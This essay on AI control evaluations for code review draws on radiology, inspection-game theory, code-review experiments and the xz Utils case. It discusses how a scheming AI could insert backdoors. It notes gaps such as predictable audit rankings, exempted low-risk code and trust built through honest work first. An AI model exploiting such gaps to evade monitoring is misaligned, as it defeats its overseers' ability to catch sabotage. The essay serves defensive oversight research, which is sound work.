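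A later hospital experiment suggests that it does. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 breast scans with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that only about 1% of scans showed cancer. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. Six of them later read all 100 scans in a single laboratory session. All six found the same seven of the 15 missed cancers, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

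| Experiment | Share of images with a target | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wolfe and colleagues | 50%, 10%, 1% | 7%, 16%, 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 50%, 10%, 2% | 10%, 19%, 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 50%, 10%, 2% | 4%, 10%, 10% |
| Evans and colleagues | 50%, about 1% | 12%, 30% |

The radiologists also knew the laboratory session was an experiment, so prevalence may not explain the whole difference. This hardly matters for a control evaluation, because auditors in a red-team exercise often know it is a test and also see far more backdoors than usual. In the payroll company's test, one of the ten changes given to the engineer each day was planted, a prevalence of 10%. In the larger example, one real backdoor a week would give a prevalence of at most 0.5% among the audited changes. If auditors recognize 88% of backdoors during the test but 70% in ordinary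 work, as the radiologists did with cancers, a measured catch rate of 70% with monitor A would be 56% in ordinary work.

None of these experiments involved code, which takes minutes to read and requires reviewers to follow its logic rather than spot a shape. The effect seems likely to go in the same direction for code, but its size could be quite different.

People are also more likely to miss a particular kind of target when that kind is rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that detection rates fell logarithmically as items became rarer. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An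 engineer who finds ordinary bugs every day could therefore still be bad at spotting a backdoor.

A human auditor can also miss a problem that the monitor correctly flagged. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read breast scans first and a radiologist read them second. The radiologists missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 13 of those 45, the AI had correctly marked the cancer and the radiologist had dismissed the mark.

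Several remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed in the laboratory, including a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the image a person hasn't looked at. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, where they scattered extra images with known targets through the task and told people afterwards where the target was. In one experiment, this raised detection of the real targets from 68% to 76%. When people searched for two kinds of target but the extra images contained only one kind, detection of the other kind did not improve.

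Airports already project fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, mainly to train and monitor staff. A software company could similarly use ten of its 200 weekly audits to test auditors with planted backdoors, removing the backdoors before they merge. This would raise the share of audits that contain a backdoor to about 5% and provide 520 tests a year of whether auditors recognize backdoors in ordinary work. Becker and colleagues' result suggests the planted backdoors would need to be varied, since practice on one kind may not help with another.

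The company could also have two people read each audited change, which would halve the number of changes it can audit. With monitor A, 100 audited changes a week would include 70% of backdoors, compared with 80% for 200. If one reader recognizes 70% of backdoors and the second recognizes 70% of those the first missed, the pair recognizes 91%, and the overall catch rate rises from 56% to 64%. If the second reader misses everything the first does, the overall rate falls to 49%. Double reading therefore catches more backdoors only if the second reader recognizes more than a third of those the first missed. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the effect of rarity and another in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases was no more sensitive than double screening.

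### Audits against an opponent who knows the rules

Ranking works well if the monitor tends to give backdoors high suspicion scores. But if the engineers always read only the top 200 changes, the change ranked 201st will never be audited, and an AI that could predict its changes' ranks would know which ones would go unaudited. Game theorists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, when they began analyzing arms control inspections (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection Games*, 1995). In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is following the rules, and that person considers the inspector's strategy when deciding whether to break them.

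*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) gives a simple example based on ticket checks in Munich. If a ticket costs 4 euros and the fine is 60, checking one passenger in 15 at random makes the average cost of dodging equal to the fare. Dodging saves money on average only if checks are less frequent than that. Munich's actual rate of checks was about right by this formula, yet the fines covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers learned to recognize the inspectors, so the checks weren't truly random.

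By the same reasoning, audits deter an AI from inserting a backdoor if it would lose on average by trying, which happens when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the chance of escaping detection times the gain from success. With random audits of 2% and auditors who recognize 70% of backdoors, the loss would have to be about 70 times the gain. With monitor A's ranking and a 56% catch rate, a loss of about 0.8 times the gain would be enough, provided that the AI can't tell in advance how the monitor will rank its change. A company shouldn't rely heavily on either figure, since it doesn't know what a scheming AI would gain from a backdoor or how much it would mind being shut down.

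The timing of audits matters for the same reason. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyzed an inspector who spreads a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of periods, against an opponent who can count them. With two days and one inspection, if the opponent loses as much when caught as it gains from a successful violation, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability one third and otherwise on the second. A violation on the first day then succeeds two thirds of the time and fails one third of the time, so it gains one third on average. Waiting, and violating on the second day only if the inspection has been used, also gains one third on average, because the inspection is used on the first day one third of the time. With any other probability, one of these options would gain the opponent more than one third.

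A team that audits the first 200 changes it receives each week audits nothing for the rest of the week. Giving every change the same 2% chance of being audited avoids this, although the weekly number of audits would vary, usually between about 170 and 230. Von Stengel showed that the inspector's best schedule does not depend on whether earlier violations succeeded, so a company could follow it without knowing whether its codebase already contains a backdoor.

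These models also suggest that a company loses little by publishing its audit rules. Von Stengel shows that if the inspector can openly commit to a random schedule, the opponent's best response is to obey the rules for as long as inspections remain. The company can announce the odds of an audit but has to keep the outcome of each draw secret. The models assume that an inspection always detects a violation in progress, which is optimistic for code. However, an engineer can still find a backdoor weeks after it merges, while the inspector in von Stengel's model cannot detect a violation later.

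Some audits should be random, but it is harder to say how many. Suppose the company spends 160 audits on the top of the ranking and draws the other 40 at random from the remaining 9,840 changes. A backdoor that the monitor ranks low then has a 0.4% chance of being audited, which is hardly a deterrent. The stronger reason for random audits is that only they can reveal backdoors that the monitor ranks low. They are much better at revealing a common problem than at ruling out a rare one, so they can't show that the codebase is clean. If a year of 2,080 random audits found nothing, and auditors recognized every backdoor they opened, the rule of three would still allow backdoors in up to 0.14% of the changes outside the top 160, or more than 700 changes.

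### Exempting low-risk changes

Companies often save reviewers' time by exempting changes that look harmless, as Anthropic does when it reserves human review for critical code. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) proves when an exemption makes sense against a strategic opponent. In its model, a defender such as a hospital announces how likely it is to audit each of several targets and sets a punishment. An attacker, such as an employee who wants to snoop in patients' records, then picks the target with the greatest expected benefit. When the defender's best strategy includes some punishment, it audits each target just enough to make it no more attractive than the attacker's best choice. It skips a target only if attacking it would be no more attractive than that even with no risk of an audit. The original model allows one audit at a time, and *Audit Games with Multiple Defender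 Resources* (2014) extends it to several auditors who can each check only some of the targets.

Suppose the company labels 2,000 of the 10,000 changes high-risk and the other 8,000 low-risk, then picks which changes to audit at random within each group. A backdoor in high-risk code is worth 10 to the attacker, a caught attempt is worth nothing, and auditors recognize every backdoor they open. If all 200 audits go to the high-risk changes, each has a 10% chance of being audited, and an attack there is worth 9 on average. Exempting the low-risk changes makes sense if a backdoor there is worth 1. If it is worth 9.5, the attacker will choose the exempt code, and the company would do better to move about 81 audits there, which would lower the expected value of an attack to about 9.4 in both groups.

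The exemption is therefore only as reliable as the company's estimate of what an attacker could gain from low-risk code. A classifier trained on past outages predicts accidents, so it may rate a change to an internal build script as low-risk even if the script is a valuable place for a backdoor.

The risk classifier also becomes one of the checks, so a control evaluation has to test it along with the monitor and the auditors. Suppose a red team plants 300 backdoors, and without any exemption the monitor ranks 240 of them (80%) in the top 200 changes of their week. The company then exempts 6,000 of its 10,000 weekly changes from audit. The classifier labels 90 of the 300 planted changes low-risk, so no one audits them. The other 210 compete with fewer honest changes, and 180 of them rank in the top 200. The correct rate is therefore 180 out of 300, or 60%. A report that counted only the changes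 eligible for audit would give 180 out of 210, or 86%, and the exemption would seem to have improved the checks.

To measure this, the red team must be free to plant backdoors in any kind of change, including kinds the company expects to exempt, and the testers must count every exempted backdoor as a miss. A retrained classifier or a wider exemption requires a new test, just as a new monitor does. Theory offers limited help with designing the classifier and the audits together. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for an existing classifier and leaves joint design to future work.

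## How well human reviewers catch flaws

The worked examples so far have mostly assumed that an engineer who reviews code containing a backdoor recognizes it about 70% of the time, a figure borrowed from radiology. Programmers in code review experiments usually did worse, and how much worse depended on the kind of flaw and whether they had been told to think about security.

### Experiments with planted flaws

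*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an online experiment with 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each person reviewed a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' vacations. The researchers did not mention security beforehand. For 80 people, the change contained SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets a user run database commands by typing them into an input field. For the other 66, the program failed to reject negative numbers, so an employee who asked to buy minus five days of vacation would receive money instead of paying it.

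Of the 80 people who reviewed code with an SQL injection flaw, 52 (65%) found it. Of the 66 who reviewed code that handled vacation days, only 14 (21%) noticed the problem with negative numbers. Both flaws come from trusting what a user types, and both are easy to fix. But programmers learn about SQL injection from textbooks, along with a standard attack, while the people reviewing the vacation code had to imagine the attack themselves. Someone writing a backdoor can choose which kind of flaw to imitate, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how often reviewers would catch one.

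The researchers then told everyone who had missed the flaw that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what it was, and let them look again. Another 13 people found the SQL injection and 7 found the problem with negative numbers. The remaining 60, or 41% of all participants, still did not find the flaw in their change.

The change also contained an ordinary bug. About half of the participants found it, but they were not detectably better than the others at finding the security flaw. A company that knows how often its reviewers catch bugs may therefore know little about how often they would catch a backdoor.

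*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) later tested the effect of a security prompt more directly. The researchers asked 150 people to review a 160-line change that handled website registration. The new code could write private user data into an error log, and it protected passwords with a method that security specialists have long considered broken. The researchers gave 33 people no special instructions and told the others to look for security flaws, giving some of them a checklist as well. The table combines the two experiments, leaving out the groups with checklists.

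| Planted flaw | Found in an ordinary review | Found after a security prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| No check for negative numbers | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |
| Private data in an error log | 1 of 33 (3%) | 19 of 41 (46%) |
| Outdated password protection | 7 of 33 (21%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The same people reviewed the vacation program twice, and the last column adds up both attempts. The two columns for the website come from different people.

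Counting both website flaws together, people found 12% without a prompt and 54% with one, about four and a half times as many. Braz and colleagues describe the effect of the prompt as an eightfold increase in the likelihood of detection, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Checklists did not significantly improve detection further, even when the researchers had tailored them to the flaws in the change.

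Telling reviewers to look for security flaws takes almost no effort, so a company that hasn't tried it is probably catching fewer flaws than it could. In the experiment, reviewers who were told this still missed nearly half of the flaws. Each person also did only one review, and the effect might fade after months of reviewing benign pull requests.

Some participants missed the flaws because they lacked the knowledge, and others because they were thinking about readability or structure. Three participants who had not been given a prompt said finding the password flaw was not their responsibility. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." Reviewers who know that an AI monitor has already read a change could easily make the same assumption.

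Asking reviewers what they look for is a poor substitute for this kind of test. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they look for in code review, only 9 mentioned security, although 105 worked on security-sensitive software. Once the researchers brought up security, 111 said they always consider it.

Reviewers hired specifically to look for vulnerabilities also miss some. In a 2013 experiment, researchers paid 30 developers to review a small web application that had seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. None found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so reviewers probably differed partly in how readily they reported a problem. Specialists may do better. Two security engineers who tried the website task before the main experiment each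 found both flaws, but two people are too few to give a catch rate.

Reviewers at a company might do better or worse than these volunteers. They know their own codebase and have more at stake. But both online experiments excluded people who left no remarks, whereas a company still counts such people as reviewers.

### Reviewing code that AI wrote

Reviewers might read code more or less carefully if they know that an AI wrote it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 Microsoft engineers to review the same four pieces of code, with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and use of AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on the engineers' ratings or on how many comments they made, but they rated identical code as less secure when the label said the author was junior.

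Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners while they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labeled parts as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labeled parts for longer, by up to 60% where the code was more complex. But judging by how far their eyes jumped between points, they did not read those parts more thoroughly.

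Neither experiment gives a catch rate. Three of the four pieces of code in the Microsoft experiment contained planted bugs, but Butler and colleagues analyzed the number of comments, not the number of bugs found. Some engineers left no comments even on code with planted bugs, and the researchers eventually required at least one comment. Khojah and colleagues also planted faults but deliberately did not score whether anyone found them.

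In ordinary work, people seem to put somewhat more effort into reviewing AI-written code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), a field study, found that reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-written code than on code written by people. Reviewers may have been more suspicious of the AI-written code, or it may have had more problems to discuss.

### How reviewers change with experience

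A reviewer's hundredth pull request from an AI may get less attention than the first. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub. Together they submitted 11,429 reviews over about seven months. The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half, and found that the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. (Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict, so reviewers were not rejecting most of the code.)

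The change is larger between the first tenth and the last tenth of people's reviews. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes halved, from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. About half of the reviewers became more approving, but 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation for the rise in approvals, meaning that people approve by reflex after many uneventful reviews. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. They also consider two other explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust, or they may have had growing backlogs and eventually let more changes through. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which fits the backlog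 explanation.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because comments record the problems a reviewer raised, not the lines the reviewer read. Even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve more code and comment less if the agents' code got better. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality over time, and all four main agents in the study received updates during the period.

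There is evidence against some simpler explanations. The pull requests did not get smaller. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general either, since approvals of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. A reviewer's experience also predicted approval better than the date did, which is somewhat at odds with the idea that the agents simply improved. But each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. People may also learn to give agents better instructions, in which case the code would improve with the reviewer's experience. Researchers could settle the question by planting known flaws among the pull requests and checking whether experienced reviewers find fewer of them.

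An AI's record of good code matters a great deal when reviewers are looking for ordinary bugs, because reading code less closely when it is usually good is a sensible way to save time. The record matters less for backdoors, because an AI that planned to insert one could first submit many useful, honest changes. A reviewer who reasonably trusted it more as a result would be easier to fool.

### The xz Utils backdoor

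A human attacker appears to have planted a backdoor in xz Utils, a free data-compression tool included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years submitting useful work and gradually took over much of the project's maintenance from an overstretched volunteer. On February 24, 2024, the project released a version containing the backdoor, which could have let the attacker take control of affected servers. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, made it public 34 days later, on March 29, after investigating why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux and few of the stable versions that most servers run.

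Code review played no part in the discovery of the XZ Utils backdoor. Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted it, had permission to publish releases without anyone else's approval, and part of the backdoor was missing from the public repository where a reviewer would have looked. The case shows that someone who earns trust through good work can be allowed to release code without review, but it doesn't show how often reviewers miss a backdoor in code they actually read.

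The 34 days are also not a good guide to how long backdoors usually last, because only discovered backdoors enter the record. This one might have gone undetected for years if logins had not slowed noticeably.

### Pull requests that nobody reviews

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes testing whether developers understand the code they accept. As background, it measures how often people review changes in 2,135 open-source repositories, most of which belong to prominent AI developers. It counts a merged pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author submitted a formal review within eight weeks.

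People reviewed about 80% of the merged pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests, so it may come from some busy repositories where people review little rather than from a general habit of merging AI-written code without review. The comparison is also less clear because many uses of AI leave no trace, so some of the pull requests with no sign of AI use probably contain AI-written code.

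Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, each of which had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. About half of their pull requests received a human review in early 2024. By 2026 the share had dropped below 30%, and in March it was 24% of 5,760 pull requests. The researchers defined the group by volume alone and did not check who or what wrote the code, so some of these accounts may run simple scripts that make routine updates rather than fleets of AI agents. The decline was smaller in repositories active throughout the study, where the rate fell to about 40%.

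Even the pull requests that people did review received fewer comments for their size. By June 2026, reviewers were making 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI pull requests as they had made on pull requests in early 2024, and 46% as many on pull requests with no sign of AI. Larger changes could explain part of the drop without any loss of attention, for instance if they include more generated files that nobody needs to read.

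As with a monitor, the share of flaws that human review stops depends on both how much is reviewed and how many of the flaws in it are caught. In March 2026, people reviewed 72% of the AI pull requests in these repositories. If they found 12% of the flaws in what they reviewed, like the participants without a prompt in the website experiment, they would stop about 9% of all flaws. If they found 54%, like those with a prompt, they would stop 39%. For the fleet operators' pull requests, 24% of which were reviewed, the same calculation gives 3% and 13%. These estimates are rough and combine very different groups of people, but they show how much a low review rate limits what even fairly good reviewers can catch.

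### Approving dangerous commands

Anthropic has directly compared people with an automated check, although the test involved commands, not code review. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user for permission before running a command on their computer. In "auto mode", a classifier (an AI system that sorts commands into safe and risky) makes most of these decisions instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a specially built test environment and knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of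 the time. The classifier blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89%.

Repetition seems to have made people less careful. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may therefore be more useful as reviewers if a company asks them fewer, more substantial questions.

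The published counts also show how much human reviewers added to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the reviewers caught only 6 of them, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. Without the reviewers, the number of missed commands would have risen only from 110 to 116.

There are several reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic was testing a feature that it was about to make the default, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Anthropic does not state how many different commands the test used. If there were only a few, the 89% rests on far fewer than 1,053 independent cases. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, and a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The real classifier is clearly more selective, because about 10% of sessions at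 one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block.

Above all, approving a command is a different job from reviewing code. A permission request interrupts someone doing other work and usually takes seconds to answer. A code reviewer has set aside time to read a whole change and a description of what it is meant to do, which should help reviewers do better than 13.6%. But the commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, while a backdoor's author tries to make it look harmless. The result is good evidence that people stop reading routine requests, but it doesn't show how often code reviewers catch flaws.

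### What a weak human baseline justifies

In the earlier example, the payroll company's engineers might have stopped either 60% or 95% of the planted changes by skimming every pull request. No group of developers in these experiments reached 95%, even after a warning that the code contained a flaw. In ordinary review, the textbook flaw was the only one that developers caught more than 60% of the time. A monitor therefore doesn't have to be very good to catch more than hurried reviewers do. A company that relies on such reviewers to stop sabotage has a strong reason to add a monitor. It also has a fairly good reason to have people read a few suspicious changes closely, with explicit instructions to look for security flaws, instead of skimming everything.

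The case for removing people altogether is weaker, because their value depends on how much they catch that the monitor missed. The payroll company's checks missed 7 of 50 planted changes. Engineers skimming the code that passed would have stopped about one of those seven if they caught 12% of them, or about four if they caught 54%. At the higher rate, removing the engineers would more than double the number of misses. People added little to Anthropic's classifier, but that result may not apply to backdoors.

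Doing better than human reviewers is also a low standard for safety. Companies could tolerate weak review because few of their programmers ever attempted sabotage, and those who did risked being fired or prosecuted. Companies have less reason to rely on either protection when an AI writes the code. The volume of code has also grown. Suppose that human reviewers stop 10% of backdoors and a new monitor stops 50%. If the company now merges eight times as much code, and the share of changes with a backdoor stays the same, more than four times as many backdoors will get through as before.

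The human baseline can also fall while a company is using it, because reviewers will probably catch fewer flaws as their workloads grow. The same monitor will then look better by comparison without catching any more. A company therefore needs a fixed limit on the number of missed backdoors it can accept. If the limit depends on how many its reviewers miss, the company could meet it by overworking them.

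## How the result depends on the code being tested

In Braz's vacation experiment, reviewers found SQL injection about three times as often as a missing check for negative numbers. Automated checks also do better on some code than on other code. A catch rate measured on one task distribution can therefore be badly wrong for a company with different code. Software engineers have faced a version of this problem since the 1970s, when they began planting bugs to estimate how many real ones they had missed.

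### Estimating hidden bugs from planted ones

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, described the method, called error seeding, in 1972. Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, summarize it. One member of a testing team plants errors in a program, and another member, who doesn't know where they are, looks for them. The team then assumes that the second person found the same share of the real errors as of the planted ones. If S is the number of planted errors, D the number of those that the tester finds, R the number of real errors that the tester finds and N the total number of real errors, then

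D / S = R / N, so N = S × R / D.

The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) explains the formula with an example about counting fish. Wildlife officers tagged 1,000 chub and put them back in a lake. Fishermen then caught 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged chub. They caught one in 20 of the tagged fish, so if they also caught one in 20 of the untagged fish, the lake held about 6,000 untagged chub.

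Suppose a team plants 100 bugs in a program, and its testers find 80 of them along with 40 real bugs. The formula estimates 100 × 40 / 80, or 50 real bugs in total, so ten are still unfound. This estimate is reliable only if real and planted bugs are equally easy to find. If the testers find real bugs only half as often as planted ones, the 40 they found are 40% of the real bugs, and 60 remain instead of ten. The same chapter compares this mistake to estimating the number of trout in the lake by counting chub.

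The assumption that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones can produce very strong claims. *Software Testing Models Against Information Security Requirements* (2013) gives a formula for testers who keep going until they have found every planted error. If they find no real errors along the way, their confidence that none exist is S / (S + 1), where S is the number of planted errors, so 19 planted errors are enough for 95%. If there were a single real error, as easy to find as the 19 planted ones, it would be equally likely to turn up at any point in the sequence of 20 discoveries, and would come last only one time in 20. But if the real error is harder to find than all the planted ones, it will come last nearly every time, so the 95% confidence is unjustified.

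A control evaluation measures only the catch rate, D / S, and doesn't estimate N. (With no real backdoors found, the formula would give N = 0 even if the checks caught only one planted backdoor in 100.) But a company that expects its checks to catch real backdoors at the measured rate still makes Mills's assumption.

### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Researchers plant bugs because they rarely have a complete list of the real ones. Without such a list, they can't measure how often a tool misses a bug, as Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues point out in *LAVA*. Several groups have since checked how well planted bugs stand in for real ones and reached different conclusions.

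The most favorable evidence concerns mutants, which are copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a "less than" sign turned into "less than or equal to". In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) compared 230,000 mutants with 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. Of the real faults, 73% were coupled to mutants, meaning that tests that detect certain mutants would also detect the real fault. Another 10% would have required new or stronger rules for making mutants, and the other 17% had no link to mutants. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after the researchers accounted for how much of the program each set ran.

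That correlation can help a company decide which of two sets of checks is better, but checks that catch 90% of mutants won't necessarily catch 90% of real faults. Individual mutants can also be poor substitutes for real faults. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 mutants with 144 real faults and found that only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault.

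Planted bugs were worse substitutes for real ones in a study of fuzzers, which are tools that feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 target programs, using more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found planted bugs significantly more easily than real ones, although newer planting tools had made planted bugs harder to find than before. The paper suggests this may be because the two kinds of bugs lay in very different places relative to the main path that fuzzers discover through a program.

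The measured catch rate can also be too low. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Red teams also choose their flaws deliberately, so a company can't assume that its measured catch rate is too high and subtract a few points.

Planted flaws can make software look about as good as people at finding errors when it is much worse at finding real ones. In earlier experiments with planted spreadsheet errors, people usually found 50% to 80% of them, and the better automatic checkers did about as well. Aurigemma and Panko instead used 44 spreadsheets containing 97 errors that business students had made by accident. People found 54 of these errors, or 56%, which was similar to their success with planted errors. Five students each ran two automatic checkers on the same spreadsheets and checked whether each error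 had a useful warning. They recorded one in five of 970 cases, or about 0.5%.

The main difference was probably the kind of error. Of the students' mistakes, 84% came from a wrong plan, such as misunderstanding how to calculate a figure, and a formula can implement a wrong plan without error. Many of the errors planted in the earlier studies were the kind the checkers' designers had in mind. But the experiment used only the checkers' warnings, not their other features, and a study of spreadsheets from real businesses found most of its errors with automatic tools, though it didn't measure how many errors its method missed. A company comparing a monitor with human reviewers could run into the same problem if its red team mostly plants flaws that look like textbook examples.

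Just and colleagues could compare their mutants with real faults because developers had already found and fixed 357 real ones. A software company has no similar collection of backdoors that its AI planted for its own reasons. It can vary the backdoors planted for the evaluation and check whether the catch rate changes much between kinds, but it can't directly check whether any of them are typical of those its AI would plant for its own reasons.

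### Context, specifications and size

Earlier AI reviewers had trouble with realistic code. PrimeVul, a 2024 dataset, corrected many wrong labels and removed duplicates from earlier collections of vulnerable code. On a measure that combines missed flaws with false alarms, one model scored 68% on an older dataset but 3% on PrimeVul. Models have improved a lot since then. According to *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026), AI tools increasingly find unknown vulnerabilities, even in code that experts or fuzzers have examined thoroughly. These discoveries show that AI reviewers can find difficult flaws in real software, but they don't give a catch rate, because nobody knows how many flaws the tools missed in the same code.

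A reviewer's accuracy depends heavily on how much of the code it can see. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could explore the whole repository and run code than when it saw little more than the changed lines. A test in which the monitor can open every relevant file may therefore overstate the catch rate at a company whose programs depend on code in other repositories or on systems the monitor can't access.

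Changed lines are especially unhelpful to a reviewer when the defect is an omission. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether smaller or older models can review the work of stronger coding agents. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to resolve issues in Python projects and judged them with the projects' official tests, which the agent had not seen. Of the 154 attempts, 101 were defective, and 76 of those omitted something the task required.

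One task was to make a search option in Django, a web framework, reject any value except true or false. The agent added a check that the value was one of the two, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to "True", so the program still accepted 1. The change looks right to anyone who doesn't think of that case. In a preliminary set with nine omissions, a small model that saw only the changed lines accepted all nine.

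Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers an organized but unverified list of requirements and possible omissions. The reviewers caught more defects but also rejected more acceptable work. On the 122 attempts outside the preliminary set, GPT-4.1 caught 69% of the defective ones and wrongly rejected 62% of the acceptable ones. When it also received the official test results, it judged all 122 correctly. A reviewer's size was a poor guide to its performance. Without test results, the largest of the six reviewers caught 28% of the defects, and the smallest caught 70%.

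Companies don't have a finished set of official tests for work that an agent has just done, so the researchers built a version that writes its own from the task description. It keeps a test only if the original code fails it, which suggests that the test checks for the missing behavior. The system then rejects the new code if it fails the test and accepts it if it passes. Cases that no check settles go to a small AI reviewer, which can abstain. On 121 attempts, this system caught 76% of the defective ones but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones, and it abstained on about 11% of all attempts.

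Failing one of these tests was fairly good evidence of a defect, and rejections on that basis were right 82% of the time. Passing was almost no evidence that the code was acceptable, since 30% of the attempts that passed were acceptable, compared with 26% of all 121 attempts. For backdoors, a pass should count for even less, because a test of the assigned task doesn't check what else the code does. The planted change in the payroll program, for example, passed every automated test.

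A clear task description helps for a similar reason. The payroll engineer caught the backdoor because a fix for rounding overtime should not need to change bank details. If the pull request had been called "clean up payment code", the same lines might have seemed reasonable. Trębacz and colleagues note that reviewers of real code often have to work with incomplete specifications, while automatic checks during a model's training can use extra information about the task. If a red team writes a precise description for each test task, the monitor may catch attacks more easily in the test than it will in real use.

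Some changes have nothing to run, such as edits to the instruction files that Yang and colleagues studied. AI tools missed nearly all of the concerns that people had raised about those edits. Of the pull requests that changed an instruction file, 69% also changed other kinds of files, typically four of them. A monitor could therefore review most of a pull request well but review the instructions for future agents poorly.

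Longer changes are harder for people to review. Aurigemma and Panko explain that formal code inspections limit each session to about 100 statements because research shows that people find a smaller share of errors in longer ones. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, but a backdoor in a large change has more harmless code around it, and connections between distant lines are harder to follow. A company should measure how the size of a change affects its own monitor instead of relying on the limit for people.

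The effect of programming language is also uncertain. Guo and colleagues measured catch rates only on defective Python code. They also tested nine other languages, but every change that agents submitted in those languages was correct, so those tests measured only how often reviewers accept good code.

### Code written by people and code written by AI

Most experience with code review comes from code that people wrote, and AI-written code has different problems. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, compared code from developers with code from three AI models. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it had more leftover debugging code and more high-risk vulnerabilities. Those models are now old, so the differences may have changed. A monitor's suspicion scores still depend on what ordinary code looks like, so a threshold that a company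 set using its engineers' code may flag far more or far less of an AI's code.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI measured how many problems a newer AI reviewer could find from a set that an earlier AI reviewer had raised and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious problems even with little computation, but as its computation was reduced, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. If a company runs its control evaluation with plenty of computation and then uses less to review thousands of changes a day, the catch rate could fall, and a test on human-written code would understate the fall.

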